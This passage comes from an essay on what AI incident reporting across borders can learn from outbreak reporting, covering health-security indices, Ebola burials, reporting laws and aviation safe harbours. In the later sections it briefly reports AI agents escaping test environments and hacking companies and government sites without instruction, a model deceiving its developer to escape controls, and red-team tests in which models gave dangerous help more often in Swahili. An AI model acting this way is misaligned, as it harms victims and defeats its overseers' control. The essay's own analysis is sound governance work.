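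Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in a group of large European countries, higher scores went with higher death rates early in the pandemic. The link had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates. The early results may have depended more on which countries the virus reached first than on preparedness.

In *The Global Health Security Index*, the New Zealand researchers Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise their 2025 study, which found that the index predicted excess deaths only outside island states. The study controlled for national income and corruption. A non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Islands had far fewer deaths on average, probably because many could close their borders effectively.

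Kavanagh and colleagues still reject the standard measures, arguing that preparedness scores have not predicted how countries fare in pandemics but that economic inequality has. They support the first claim with the study by Haider and colleagues, whose death counts stop in July 2020, and the second with their own analysis. Ledesma and colleagues' figures give only modest support to the claim about inequality. More equal countries tended to have lower mortality ratios, but the correlation was −0.17, compared with −0.60 for government effectiveness.

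These results weaken the claim that the index reflects a purely Western idea of preparedness that fails everywhere else. The index measures trust and social conditions in its risk environment category, although critics say it favours laboratories and written plans. Both Ledesma and colleagues and Boyd and colleagues found that this category had the strongest link with fewer deaths. It was also the United States' lowest-ranked category, at 19th.

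NTI (2021) lets users change the weights, so anyone who thinks risk environment deserves more weight can add it. Doubling that category's weight lowers the average of the six American category scores for 2019 only from about 83 to about 82. The choice of questions, which users cannot change, matters more. Kavanagh and colleagues want preparedness measures to include the capacity of community-led organisations. They argue that such groups, which Kenya had built up in response to HIV, helped the country do better against COVID-19 than its official capacity suggested. The omission of these groups is the most plausible gap in the index's concept of preparedness, although nobody has shown that including them would improve its predictions.

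An African version of the index followed in July 2026. According to AHS Index (2026), a group of African experts gave it strategic direction and Africa CDC suggested priorities. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) reports an average score of 41.5 for the 54 African countries. The countries scored much higher on developing vaccines and treatments (56.5) than on getting them to people (20.7).

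The African version added material on climate and regional cooperation but kept essentially the same six categories. The African experts may have found these categories sensible. They may also have had little room to change them, because NTI and two other organisations from outside Africa co-led the project with one African foundation, and the Gates Foundation paid for it.

### Burials in the West African Ebola epidemic

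The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 infected more than 28,000 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Many families there wash and touch their dead before burial, and the bodies of people who have died of Ebola are highly infectious. Responders at first treated these burial practices mainly as a problem of ignorance. They told people to stop, and sent teams in protective suits to take the bodies away.

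In Sierra Leone in 2014, observers saw workers load unmarked body bags into a truck and put bodies in unmarked graves. Some burial teams ignored religious practices or did not let relatives watch the burial. *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* concludes that such treatment may have discouraged families from reporting deaths and so helped the virus spread. Families understood that people would hide a body if reporting it meant a shameful burial, but the first plans had left this out.

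One dispute in Guinea comes closer to hermeneutical injustice. Members of the Kissi people believed that burying a pregnant woman with the fetus still inside her would bring disaster on the village. They wanted to remove the fetus, which would have been extremely dangerous, and responders refused. Julienne Anoko, an anthropologist working with the WHO, asked the elders whether their tradition had a remedy for cases where removal was impossible. It had a ritual of reparation, and the burial went ahead safely. The villagers could explain their fear to each other, but the responders' way of thinking did not account for it until Anoko asked about a remedy.

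By November 2014 the WHO had issued a procedure for "safe and dignified" burials, written with religious organisations. Trained teams still handled the body, but families could take part in prayers, choose clothing or a shroud, and see where the grave was.

The best evidence on infections comes from interviews with relatives and neighbours in six districts where the Red Cross ran burials. *Estimating the number of secondary Ebola cases resulting from an unsafe burial* puts the average at 2.58 new cases per unsafe burial. On that basis, the Red Cross programme may have prevented between 1,411 and 10,452 cases, or 4.9% to 36.5% of the epidemic, and even the lower figure is a large benefit.

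However, the estimate doesn't separate the value of dignity from that of safety. A team that seized every body by force might have prevented just as many infections per burial. The argument for dignity is that families reported more deaths when they trusted the teams. This is plausible, and the assessment in Sierra Leone supports it, but the evidence is a small number of observations. A direct test would compare how many deaths families reported before and after the change in similar districts, adjusting for whatever else improved at the same time.

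The interviews also suggest that outsiders paid too much attention to funerals. People who had cared for a patient at home were 2.6 to 5.9 times as likely to catch Ebola as those who touched only the dead body, and nearly half of the contacts had been exposed both before and after the death. Some infections that seemed to result from custom therefore came from nursing a dying relative, often because no treatment bed was available.

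Fillol and colleagues cite research by Lauer arguing that outsiders discredited African experts during the epidemic. If Lauer is right, this was testimonial rather than hermeneutical injustice, because the experts spoke the same scientific language as the people who dismissed them.

### Who sets research agendas

Decisions about research influence which concepts are available when the next epidemic begins. *Tracing epistemic injustice in global antimicrobial resistance research* (Cheah, Lewycka and de Vries, 2025) examines research on drug-resistant infections, which do the most harm in poorer countries. A WHO committee that set priorities for this research acknowledged that Europe and the Americas were over-represented among its members. Cheah and colleagues say that most of the money goes to basic science and new antibiotics, while cheap diagnostic tests, antibiotic use on farms and infection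 prevention get less attention.

Cheah and colleagues argue that such blind spots can cause harm. When clinics in Afghanistan, Uganda and Tanzania introduced rapid malaria tests to reduce unnecessary malaria treatment, they prescribed more antibiotics. This is a good example of a policy that did not account for how clinics work, but Cheah and colleagues do not show that a more representative committee would have foreseen the problem.

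Funding for research on neglected tropical diseases, a group of infections and other conditions that mainly affect poor people, is even more concentrated. Bhaumik (2024) calculates in *On the nature and structure of epistemic injustice* that organisations in countries where these diseases are mostly absent received 75% of direct research funding between 2007 and 2022. Rich countries have more laboratories and provide much of the money, so the figure alone does not prove that anyone underrated researchers elsewhere.

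Bhaumik's account of snakebite is stronger evidence. The WHO's definition of a neglected tropical disease favours conditions that a simple intervention can control or eliminate. Snakebite does not fit this definition well because nobody can eliminate snakes. To get it on the list, campaigners had to present antivenom as a "magic bullet". When African specialists objected that the campaign had not properly involved African experts, others dismissed this as an attempt to create controversy. Questions about who owned the rights to antivenoms, which mattered greatly in Africa, went unaddressed. The official category influenced what people could successfully say about the disease, which is much closer to Fricker's idea than a funding gap is.

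Researchers in low- and middle-income countries are also underrepresented in the debate about these inequalities. Amri, Filart and colleagues (2025), in *Decolonizing global health*, reviewed 99 articles on removing colonial influence from global health and found that only 22% of first authors worked in these countries. The review covered only articles in English, which probably lowers the figure.

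### Inequality, injustice and mistaken local claims

If every gap in money, staff or authorship counts as epistemic injustice, the term adds nothing to "inequality". Bhaumik nearly concedes this, noting that most proposed remedies serve other kinds of justice and might help knowers only as a side effect. Cheah and colleagues try to distinguish epistemic injustice from other kinds, but they also count missing data from places with too few laboratories as epistemic injustice. A laboratory shortage can leave people's illnesses unrecorded even if everyone respects them as knowers.

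A narrower use of the term would require an identifiable idea that the official concepts left out, and evidence that it was left out because the people who held it were excluded. Snakebite probably qualifies. The regional alarm meets the first condition, but nobody has shown that states rejected it because of who wanted it, and some affected governments may have had their own reasons to prefer a high threshold.

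The opposite mistake is to treat a claim as knowledge because it is local. In August 2014 a rumour spread in Nigeria that drinking salt water prevented Ebola, and at least two people died after trying it. Officials also made bad claims. Early posters in West Africa said that Ebola had no cure. No drug could cure it at the time, but the message gave sick people little reason to go to a treatment centre, where basic care improved their chances of survival.

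Avoiding a credibility deficit does not require believing everything a marginalised group says. Wild and colleagues, who strongly support the use of Indigenous knowledge, warn against applying one community's experience across the planet. People can also know one part of a problem well and be wrong about another. A family in Sierra Leone could be right that burials without prayers would lead people to hide their dead, but wrong that washing the body was safe.

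## How AI risks are reported across borders and how far the comparison with outbreaks holds

AI has no counterpart to the International Health Regulations (IHR), under which states report outbreaks to a single organisation. Companies report AI incidents to the governments that regulate them, scientists write assessments, and members of the public add reports of harm to online databases. A country that uses AI models but builds none can usually find somewhere to send a warning, but nobody who receives it through the main channels is obliged to answer.

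### Who reports what to whom

These were the main channels in December 2026. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | Does it bind? | What a country without frontier developers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Nothing formal, if it is outside the EU |
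| EU code of practice | The same, with set deadlines | Only companies that sign | Nothing formal |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers and members of the public, to a state office | Yes, for developers | Send in a report, with no right to a reply |
| OECD incident reporting framework | Suggests what any incident report should contain | No | Use the format |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies, to the public, on how they manage risks | No | Read the answers |
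| International AI Safety Report | Scientists, to governments and the public | No | Contribute experts, if invited |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, to all UN members | No | Nominate experts and question the findings |
| Network of national AI institutes | Institutes, to each other, mostly on testing | No | Join, as Kenya did |
| US-China incident channel | Each government, to the other | A political promise | Nothing |

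Of these, only the European and Californian laws require anyone to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in 2025.

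The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under that rule, the company reports to the authority of the EU member state where the incident occurred. If the same software causes the same harm in Nairobi, the rule doesn't designate an authority to receive the report.

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law keeps the reports out of public records and provides for anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. A foreign ministry could learn of an incident from a summary, but too late to act and without knowing whose model was involved.

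Both laws mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights has to be reported only once it has led to harm such as death or injury. The one clear exception they found is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. Under the IHR, by contrast, a state may have to report an event before anybody has died.

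Counting incidents one at a time also hides harm that is spread over many countries. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice everywhere and one person dies in each of 60 countries, each national authority sees only one death, and the 60 deaths may never meet the single-incident threshold. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with EU rules that require banks to add together computer failures that share a root cause.

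The voluntary channels are easier to use, but their reports are also easier to ignore. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which held 657 and 905 entries respectively in May 2024. Anyone in any country can submit a case to either, and editors review it before publication. Neither offers an incentive to report, and no company has to respond to an entry. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor as well as its reporting framework.

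The scientific bodies work too slowly to raise an alarm. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises published research. The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, reports once a year. It can have no more than two members of the same nationality, so it may help countries without AI companies influence which dangers count as important, but it has no duty to investigate an incident that one of them reports. The network of AI institutes is less formal, and Kenya was among its founding members in 2024. Membership gives Kenyan officials colleagues to call, but those colleagues have no duty to act.

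The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. Neither announcement defines an incident or sets a deadline. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that an earlier proposal covered incidents that threaten national security. They also describe the rivalry and accusations of theft that make such a system difficult. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still spoke of the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

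A direct line between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is useful even if no other country can join it, because a misread incident between them could be especially dangerous. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. But if an American or Chinese model causes damage in Brazil, the Brazilian government will need another way to ask about it.

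### How AI incidents differ from outbreaks

| | Outbreak | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state where it happens | Usually the company that built the model |
| Who caused the hazard | Usually nobody in particular | The company, or someone misusing its product |
| Who can check the claim | Any competent laboratory with a sample or sequence | Often only the company, or a government it has let in |
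| What penalty may follow | Travel and trade restrictions | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers, limits on research or sales |
| Who bears it | Travellers, hotel workers, exporters | Mainly the company, and users who lose a service |

The most important difference is that an AI developer usually reports a danger it created. South Africa did not create Omicron, so the losses it suffered after reporting the variant were hard to justify as punishment. A company whose careless testing let a model injure people should probably pay damages, whoever reveals the fault. It is penalised for honesty only if it loses more by reporting the fault than it would have lost if a journalist had exposed it.

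That extra loss can still be large when the journalist would probably never have found out. Aviation has dealt with this for decades, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites American aviation reporting systems that give people who report safety problems limited immunity from enforcement. Compensation is harder to transfer from health to AI. Paying a hotel owner in Cape Town for a lost season seems fair, but few people would want a public fund to pay an AI company for reputational damage after its own product failed.

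The distinction has exceptions. A laboratory accident can start an outbreak, in which case the state that reports the outbreak may also be responsible for it. Criminals can misuse a carefully tested model, which puts its developer closer to South Africa's position.

AI also differs from outbreaks in that a few countries build frontier models and nearly every country uses them. The developer has the records of what the model did, while people abroad see what happened next. Gomez and colleagues argue that for some dangers nobody can see both kinds of evidence.

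A made-up example shows why a developer could miss a harm that is obvious locally. Say a model handles a billion conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one out of every 10 million, or 100 a day. If those answers are spread evenly and Malawians hold 100,000 conversations a day, Malawians will get about one every 100 days, and their doctors will probably notice nothing. Now say the failure occurs only in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language. All 100 dangerous answers a day reach Malawians, while the developer's overall failure rate is still one in 10 million. A warning from a clinic in Lilongwe would then be worth far more than Malawi's share of users suggests.

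The complaint would also go to the AI company, which has the most to lose from believing it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) is mainly about how AI outputs misrepresent people, but it opens with a case that fits reporting better. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply, residents complained of foul, discoloured water, and the authorities responsible for the change dismissed them until academics found alarming levels of lead. Prejudice may have contributed, but so may the wish to avoid blame. An AI company that receives a complaint from Malawi also has reason to avoid blame, so a poor response from it is weaker evidence of testimonial injustice than one from a neutral body would be.

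A claim about an AI system is sometimes easy to check. Anyone can type the same request into a public chatbot and see whether it gives the same harmful answer, at least until the company changes the model. It is much harder to check what an AI agent did inside a company's systems or what an unreleased model can do. A developer that published everything needed to verify a dangerous capability might give that capability to criminals, or give a competitor the results of years of costly work. Virus samples also have commercial value, as Indonesia's dispute over bird flu showed, but a health ministry can usually share a virus's genetic sequence without teaching anyone how to cause an outbreak.

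### The weaknesses in encryption

American AI companies have recently had to report findings they could not safely publish. In early December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had promptly told the US government.

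VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks had been going on since the summer. He writes that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

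On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Two days later, Faisal (2026) summarized a New York Times story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. According to that story, the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

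What the agency asked for is disputed. VandeHei also says that the administration requested a pause and that it is unclear whether every company complied. In their statement, the companies announce no pause and defend continued testing, arguing that defenders need time and that adversaries could make the same discoveries. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

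If the reports are right, disclosure led to a restriction, much as it did for South Africa, but there is little sign of epistemic injustice. The government believed the companies and consulted them closely on what to disclose and when. South African scientists had no such say over the travel bans. The companies' warning also sped up the move to new encryption, which they wanted.

The restriction was also more closely tied to the danger than the flight bans were. Pausing research might keep an attack method from being developed or stolen, whereas barring flights from Johannesburg did nothing to reduce the virus there. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The companies have not said what a pause would cost them, but both are rich and have many other lines of research. Some of the losses fell on cryptocurrency investors, since that week's warnings about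 encryption unsettled the markets.

A pause could still discourage future reports. A laboratory that expects one may test its models less thoroughly for dangerous abilities, just as a government that fears travel bans may prefer not to look for outbreaks. There is no evidence that this has happened. The risk would be easier to judge if the government had published its reasons. VandeHei writes that the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models resembles "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government acted sensibly in this case.

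People who use the same encryption in other countries may have the strongest complaint. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) objects that the US government has not said which cryptography is affected, and that experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. If they speak, they risk losing access to information about the biggest event in their field. A central bank in Ghana can follow the NSA's public advice but can't check how urgent it is.

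There is a good argument for secrecy here, because naming a weakness before banks have replaced the affected software would help attackers find it. But secrecy also made other governments depend on Washington's judgement for months, unless Washington told some of them privately. Neither reporting law would clearly have treated the discovery as an incident, since nobody had been harmed. Under the IHR's questions, it would have qualified for reporting because it was serious, unusual and certain to matter across borders.

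### Warnings from countries that build no frontier models

The Russian state newspaper Российская газета, in *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* (2026), reported that American models had carried out cyberattacks on digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that the developers learned of this only much later. That delay is consistent with a case from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent tried to leave its isolated test environment and spent days hacking a company. OpenAI did not notice until a week later, according to Forbes México's *Agente de IA pasó días hackeando una empresa* (2026).

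Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on at least four more incidents, in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to hack government and university websites without being instructed to. Researchers and government officials described these attacks, which shows that outsiders can bring such incidents to light.

The attacks in Mexico show that the victim may have evidence before the developer does, as a rural clinic may see a new disease before the capital's laboratory. The victim may also misread the evidence, because someone who runs a university's servers and sees an intrusion has no obvious reason to suspect an AI agent rather than a human hacker. No public warning from Mexico is known, so the attacks cannot show how anyone would have received one.

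Malaysia and Indonesia publicly warned about Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women and children without consent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI in early January demanding effective safeguards. The regulator said the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block later that month, after X added safeguards.

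The companies do not seem to have disbelieved the Malaysian regulator. The images were public, and anyone could check them. The regulator thought the companies' first reply inadequate, and they gave a better one after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the product. Authorities in Britain, the European Union, India and California were also putting pressure on xAI that month, so nobody outside the company can say how much the two blocks contributed. European complaints had not stopped the images at once either, so prejudice against South-East Asian regulators was probably not the main reason for the weak first reply.

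In an outbreak, the country that gives the warning is usually the one that faces restrictions, as South Africa did when other countries imposed them. Malaysia both gave the warning and imposed the restriction, and the loss fell on xAI, the company it was complaining about, and on Malaysians who wanted to use Grok. A country that uses AI but does not develop it therefore has less reason to fear being penalized for reporting than a country that finds a virus. Its difficulty is getting a company to act. A company has some reason to care about being blocked in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people, but xAI would lose almost nothing if Malawi blocked Grok.

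### Arguments for copying public health

Gomez and colleagues want AI governance to borrow directly from outbreak reporting. Under the IHR, a few events are considered dangerous enough to report automatically. Countries must report even one case of smallpox to the WHO, however mild it looks. Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events in the same way: the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over its model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that in these cases the time to act is short and the developer may never see the resulting harm.

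The researchers tested their eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The deepfake incident qualified only after the researchers grouped many smaller harms together. Because they both designed the criteria and chose the cases, the exercise is better for finding gaps than for showing how often the criteria would be right.

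Gomez and colleagues' own results raise a serious objection to the outbreak model, because some harms from AI have no beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. A harm like this is always severe somewhere and always international, so an alarm designed for outbreaks would either ring constantly or never ring. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud.

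Public health has methods for diseases that never go away. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of AI harm into phases, such as "endemic" and unmitigated, or rare and mitigated, and following each type over time. But this requires knowing how many people are exposed. If reports of a harm double while use of the model triples, the rate has fallen by a third, but someone who counts only the reports will think the harm is getting worse. Weak testing caused the same problem when researchers compared COVID-19 deaths, but for AI the missing figures exist. Private companies know how much people use their models and usually publish little about it by country.

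*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which draws on India's experience, proposes extending the work of a UN body, the International Telecommunication Union, to AI incidents. The union already helps countries set up teams that respond to computer attacks. The proposal would suit a country with no AI institute, because it may already have such a team. The team could document an attack and pass on a warning, but it would still need the developer's records to find out what the model had done.

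These proposals borrow much more from the reporting half of the IHR bargain than from the half that limits how others respond. Those limits have worked badly for outbreaks, and they would suit companies poorly because governments sometimes have good reason to restrict a company's products. Aviation may be a better model for penalties. Gomez and colleagues note that its international rules require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame. Airlines, like AI developers, often report dangers they helped to cause. The comparison with aviation is also imperfect, because accident investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, while most governments have no access to a frontier model's weights or logs.

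## Reporting rules for AI that the health cases support

The failures in the health cases suggest five rules for reporting AI dangers. People who report promptly and truthfully would get some protection from penalties. Anyone who imposes restrictions after a report would have to state the evidence, treat like cases alike and set an end date. A body that dismisses a warning would have to give reasons. Institutes in more countries would get money and access to models so they could test claims themselves. Those who report would also take part in deciding the response. A regulator or a company could adopt most of these rules without waiting for a treaty, but each of the five has drawbacks.

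### An invented warning from Kenya

An invented example helps to show what the rules would change. A Kenyan institute sends a widely used foreign chatbot 400 requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a poison, first in English and then in Swahili. The chatbot gives dangerous help 4 times in English (1%) and 60 times in Swahili (15%). The institute tells the developer three things:

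- *The finding.* The model gives dangerous help far more often in Swahili.
- *The severity.* Some of the answers are detailed enough for an untrained person to hurt someone.
- *The advice.* A filter on Swahili requests would fix the problem, and the developer should not withdraw the model, because Kenyan clinics and schools rely on it.

The developer could believe the finding but doubt the severity, much as foreign officials believed that Omicron existed but doubted South African doctors' reports about the illness. It could also believe both and still reject the advice, which combines a technical forecast about the filter with a judgement about whose losses matter.

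Real tests have found milder problems of this kind. Kenya's AI Safety Institute reviewed Swahili answers in a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of AI institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that many answers mixed Swahili with English and that some models misunderstood the request. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that some models gave partial harmful instructions despite adding a disclaimer.

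### Protection for prompt and truthful reports

South Africa began losing tourists within hours of reporting Omicron, and fear of such losses gives any government a reason to delay reporting. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that outside testers of AI models also risk penalties, including loss of access and legal threats. Under the first rule, the developer could not close the Kenyan institute's account or sue it over an honest test that it reported promptly, even if the finding turned out to be wrong. Protecting the institute would not reward careless development, because it did not build the model.

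Protecting the developer is much harder to justify. A country does not make the virus it reports, but the developer may have skipped Swahili tests to save money. If it can escape every consequence by reporting the fault, it has little reason to pay for those tests next time.

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

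The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975 and arranged for NASA, the space agency, to run it. Pilots therefore do not have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA may not use a report against the person who sent it. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns of one in another way. But it waives any fine or licence suspension, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), if the person meets these conditions:

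- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These exclusions answer much of the objection about carelessness. A pilot who causes an accident does not qualify for the waiver, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent also matters. Shackelford, a law firm, describes a case in which a judge found that a pilot's violation was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, and an appeal board agreed. By similar reasoning, a developer that released its model after seeing the Swahili failure in its own tests should not qualify.

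The programme mostly covers near misses and small violations, whereas the main AI reporting laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries routinely track theirs. A developer that discovers the Swahili fault before anyone is hurt is in the position that aviation protects best, but aviation offers no precedent for excusing the company once somebody has been poisoned.

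The aviation system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million, and NASA had issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the reports contributed to reforms such as the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight. But it calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

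European evidence is similarly inconclusive. EU law requires people to report aviation incidents and protects those who do, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar combination for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that yearly reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than air traffic growth would explain. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights, but the rate was already falling before the law took effect in late 2015, and the Commission drew "no firm conclusions" about whether the law had reduced accidents. Protection was also uneven in practice, and only 4 of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew that their country had a body responsible for protecting reporters.

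An engineer who reports the Swahili fault from inside the company is like a pilot or a mechanic, and the company is like an airline. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) describes the agency's separate scheme for businesses. But Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, reports that where regulators set too few limits on such schemes, some operators used them to avoid punishment despite evidence that they had not acted in the best interests of safety.

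A better rule for developers would waive fines but not compensation for victims. In an invented example, suppose a fault does 10 units of harm, for which victims can claim 10, and the regulator can add a fine of 10. If the company hides the fault and somebody exposes it, the company also pays a concealment penalty of 20. With a 0.4 chance of exposure, hiding the fault has an expected cost of 0.4 × (10 + 10 + 20) = 16.

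| What a company that reports must pay | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation and fine | 20 | 16 |
| Compensation only | 10 | 16 |
| Nothing | 0 | 16 |

Without protection, a company interested only in money hides the fault. Waiving the fine is enough to make it report, and it still has a reason to test in Swahili before release because it must pay for the harm. Full immunity removes that reason and adds no benefit. But if the chance of exposure is only 0.2, hiding costs 8 and the waiver is not enough. The regulator would then have to raise the concealment penalty above 30 or make exposure more likely, for instance by funding outside tests.

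This reply depends on victims being able to claim, and a Kenyan who is harmed may have no practical way to sue a foreign developer. Waiving the fine would then give the developer close to full immunity, so a regulator should offer the waiver only to companies that accept claims from people harmed abroad.

Protection must also last. An American law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). A company is less likely to disclose a fault if that protection might expire before it is needed.

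False alarms are another risk. A rival could exaggerate the Swahili fault to damage the developer, or a government could use a weak finding as an excuse to keep out a foreign product. The rule should therefore protect honest mistakes but not invented or selectively reported results. It should also require the institute to give the developer the requests and answers, privately if publication would help criminals. With these, a developer can expose a fabricated finding in an afternoon. If the model really fails 15% of the time, the chance that 30 similar requests all produce safe answers is 0.85³⁰, or about 0.8%. Claims about what an unreleased model can do are much harder for outsiders to check, so a developer that exaggerates its own model's dangers to attract attention might get away with it for longer.

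### Conditions on restrictions

The United States kept Uganda under Ebola restrictions for months after its last case. The second rule would make such decisions harder to defend by requiring whoever imposes a restriction to state the evidence for it, explain any difference from their treatment of similar cases, and let it expire unless they renew it.

In the invented example, the developer's easiest response might be to switch the model off in Kenya. Kenyan nurses would then lose a tool because their country's institute had reported a fault in it, much as South African hotels lost guests. The fault would also remain for anyone who typed the same request elsewhere, such as in London. Swahili is an official language in Tanzania and Uganda too, and people commonly use it in Rwanda, Burundi and parts of Congo, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

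The rule would require the developer to say what it had done about faults of similar size in English or Norwegian. If it had fixed those with a filter while the model stayed online, it would need a reason to treat Swahili differently. It might have one, for example if it employed nobody who could check a Swahili filter, but that would justify only a short pause while it hired someone, not a permanent withdrawal.

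Governments and companies sometimes have to act before they have proof. If a model is telling people how to make poison, someone could die while a second laboratory repeats the test. Under the rule, whoever imposes a restriction would still have to state the evidence, however thin. "One credible report, which nobody has yet repeated" would be enough for the first week. To extend the restriction for a month, the developer or regulator would have to show that someone had tried to repeat the finding. Later extensions would require a current failure rate and an estimate of what users were losing. The standard of evidence would rise as better evidence became available, which did not happen with the American travel ban on southern Africa in December 2021.

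A restriction with an end date might lapse through inattention while the danger remains, or officials may keep renewing it out of habit, as the United States may have done with Uganda. A lapse matters little for the Swahili fault, because another 400 requests would show whether it was still there, but a government dealing with stolen model weights would need a longer period. To prevent habitual renewal, each renewal should have to cite evidence gathered since the last one.

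Article 43 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) requires governments to support restrictions with evidence and review them within three months, but governments have often ignored it with few consequences. A rule for AI would work better only if a court or regulator could lift an unjustified restriction and a foreign institute could ask it to do so. Even then, such a rule could not make a company offer its product in Kenya.

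### Reasons for setting a warning aside

British officials came close to following the third rule during the Omicron wave. Susan Hopkins of the UK Health Security Agency told MPs roughly how many hospital patients her agency needed before it could compare Omicron with Delta, so everyone knew what evidence would settle the question. But Boris Johnson simply said the idea of a milder virus was something to set on one side.

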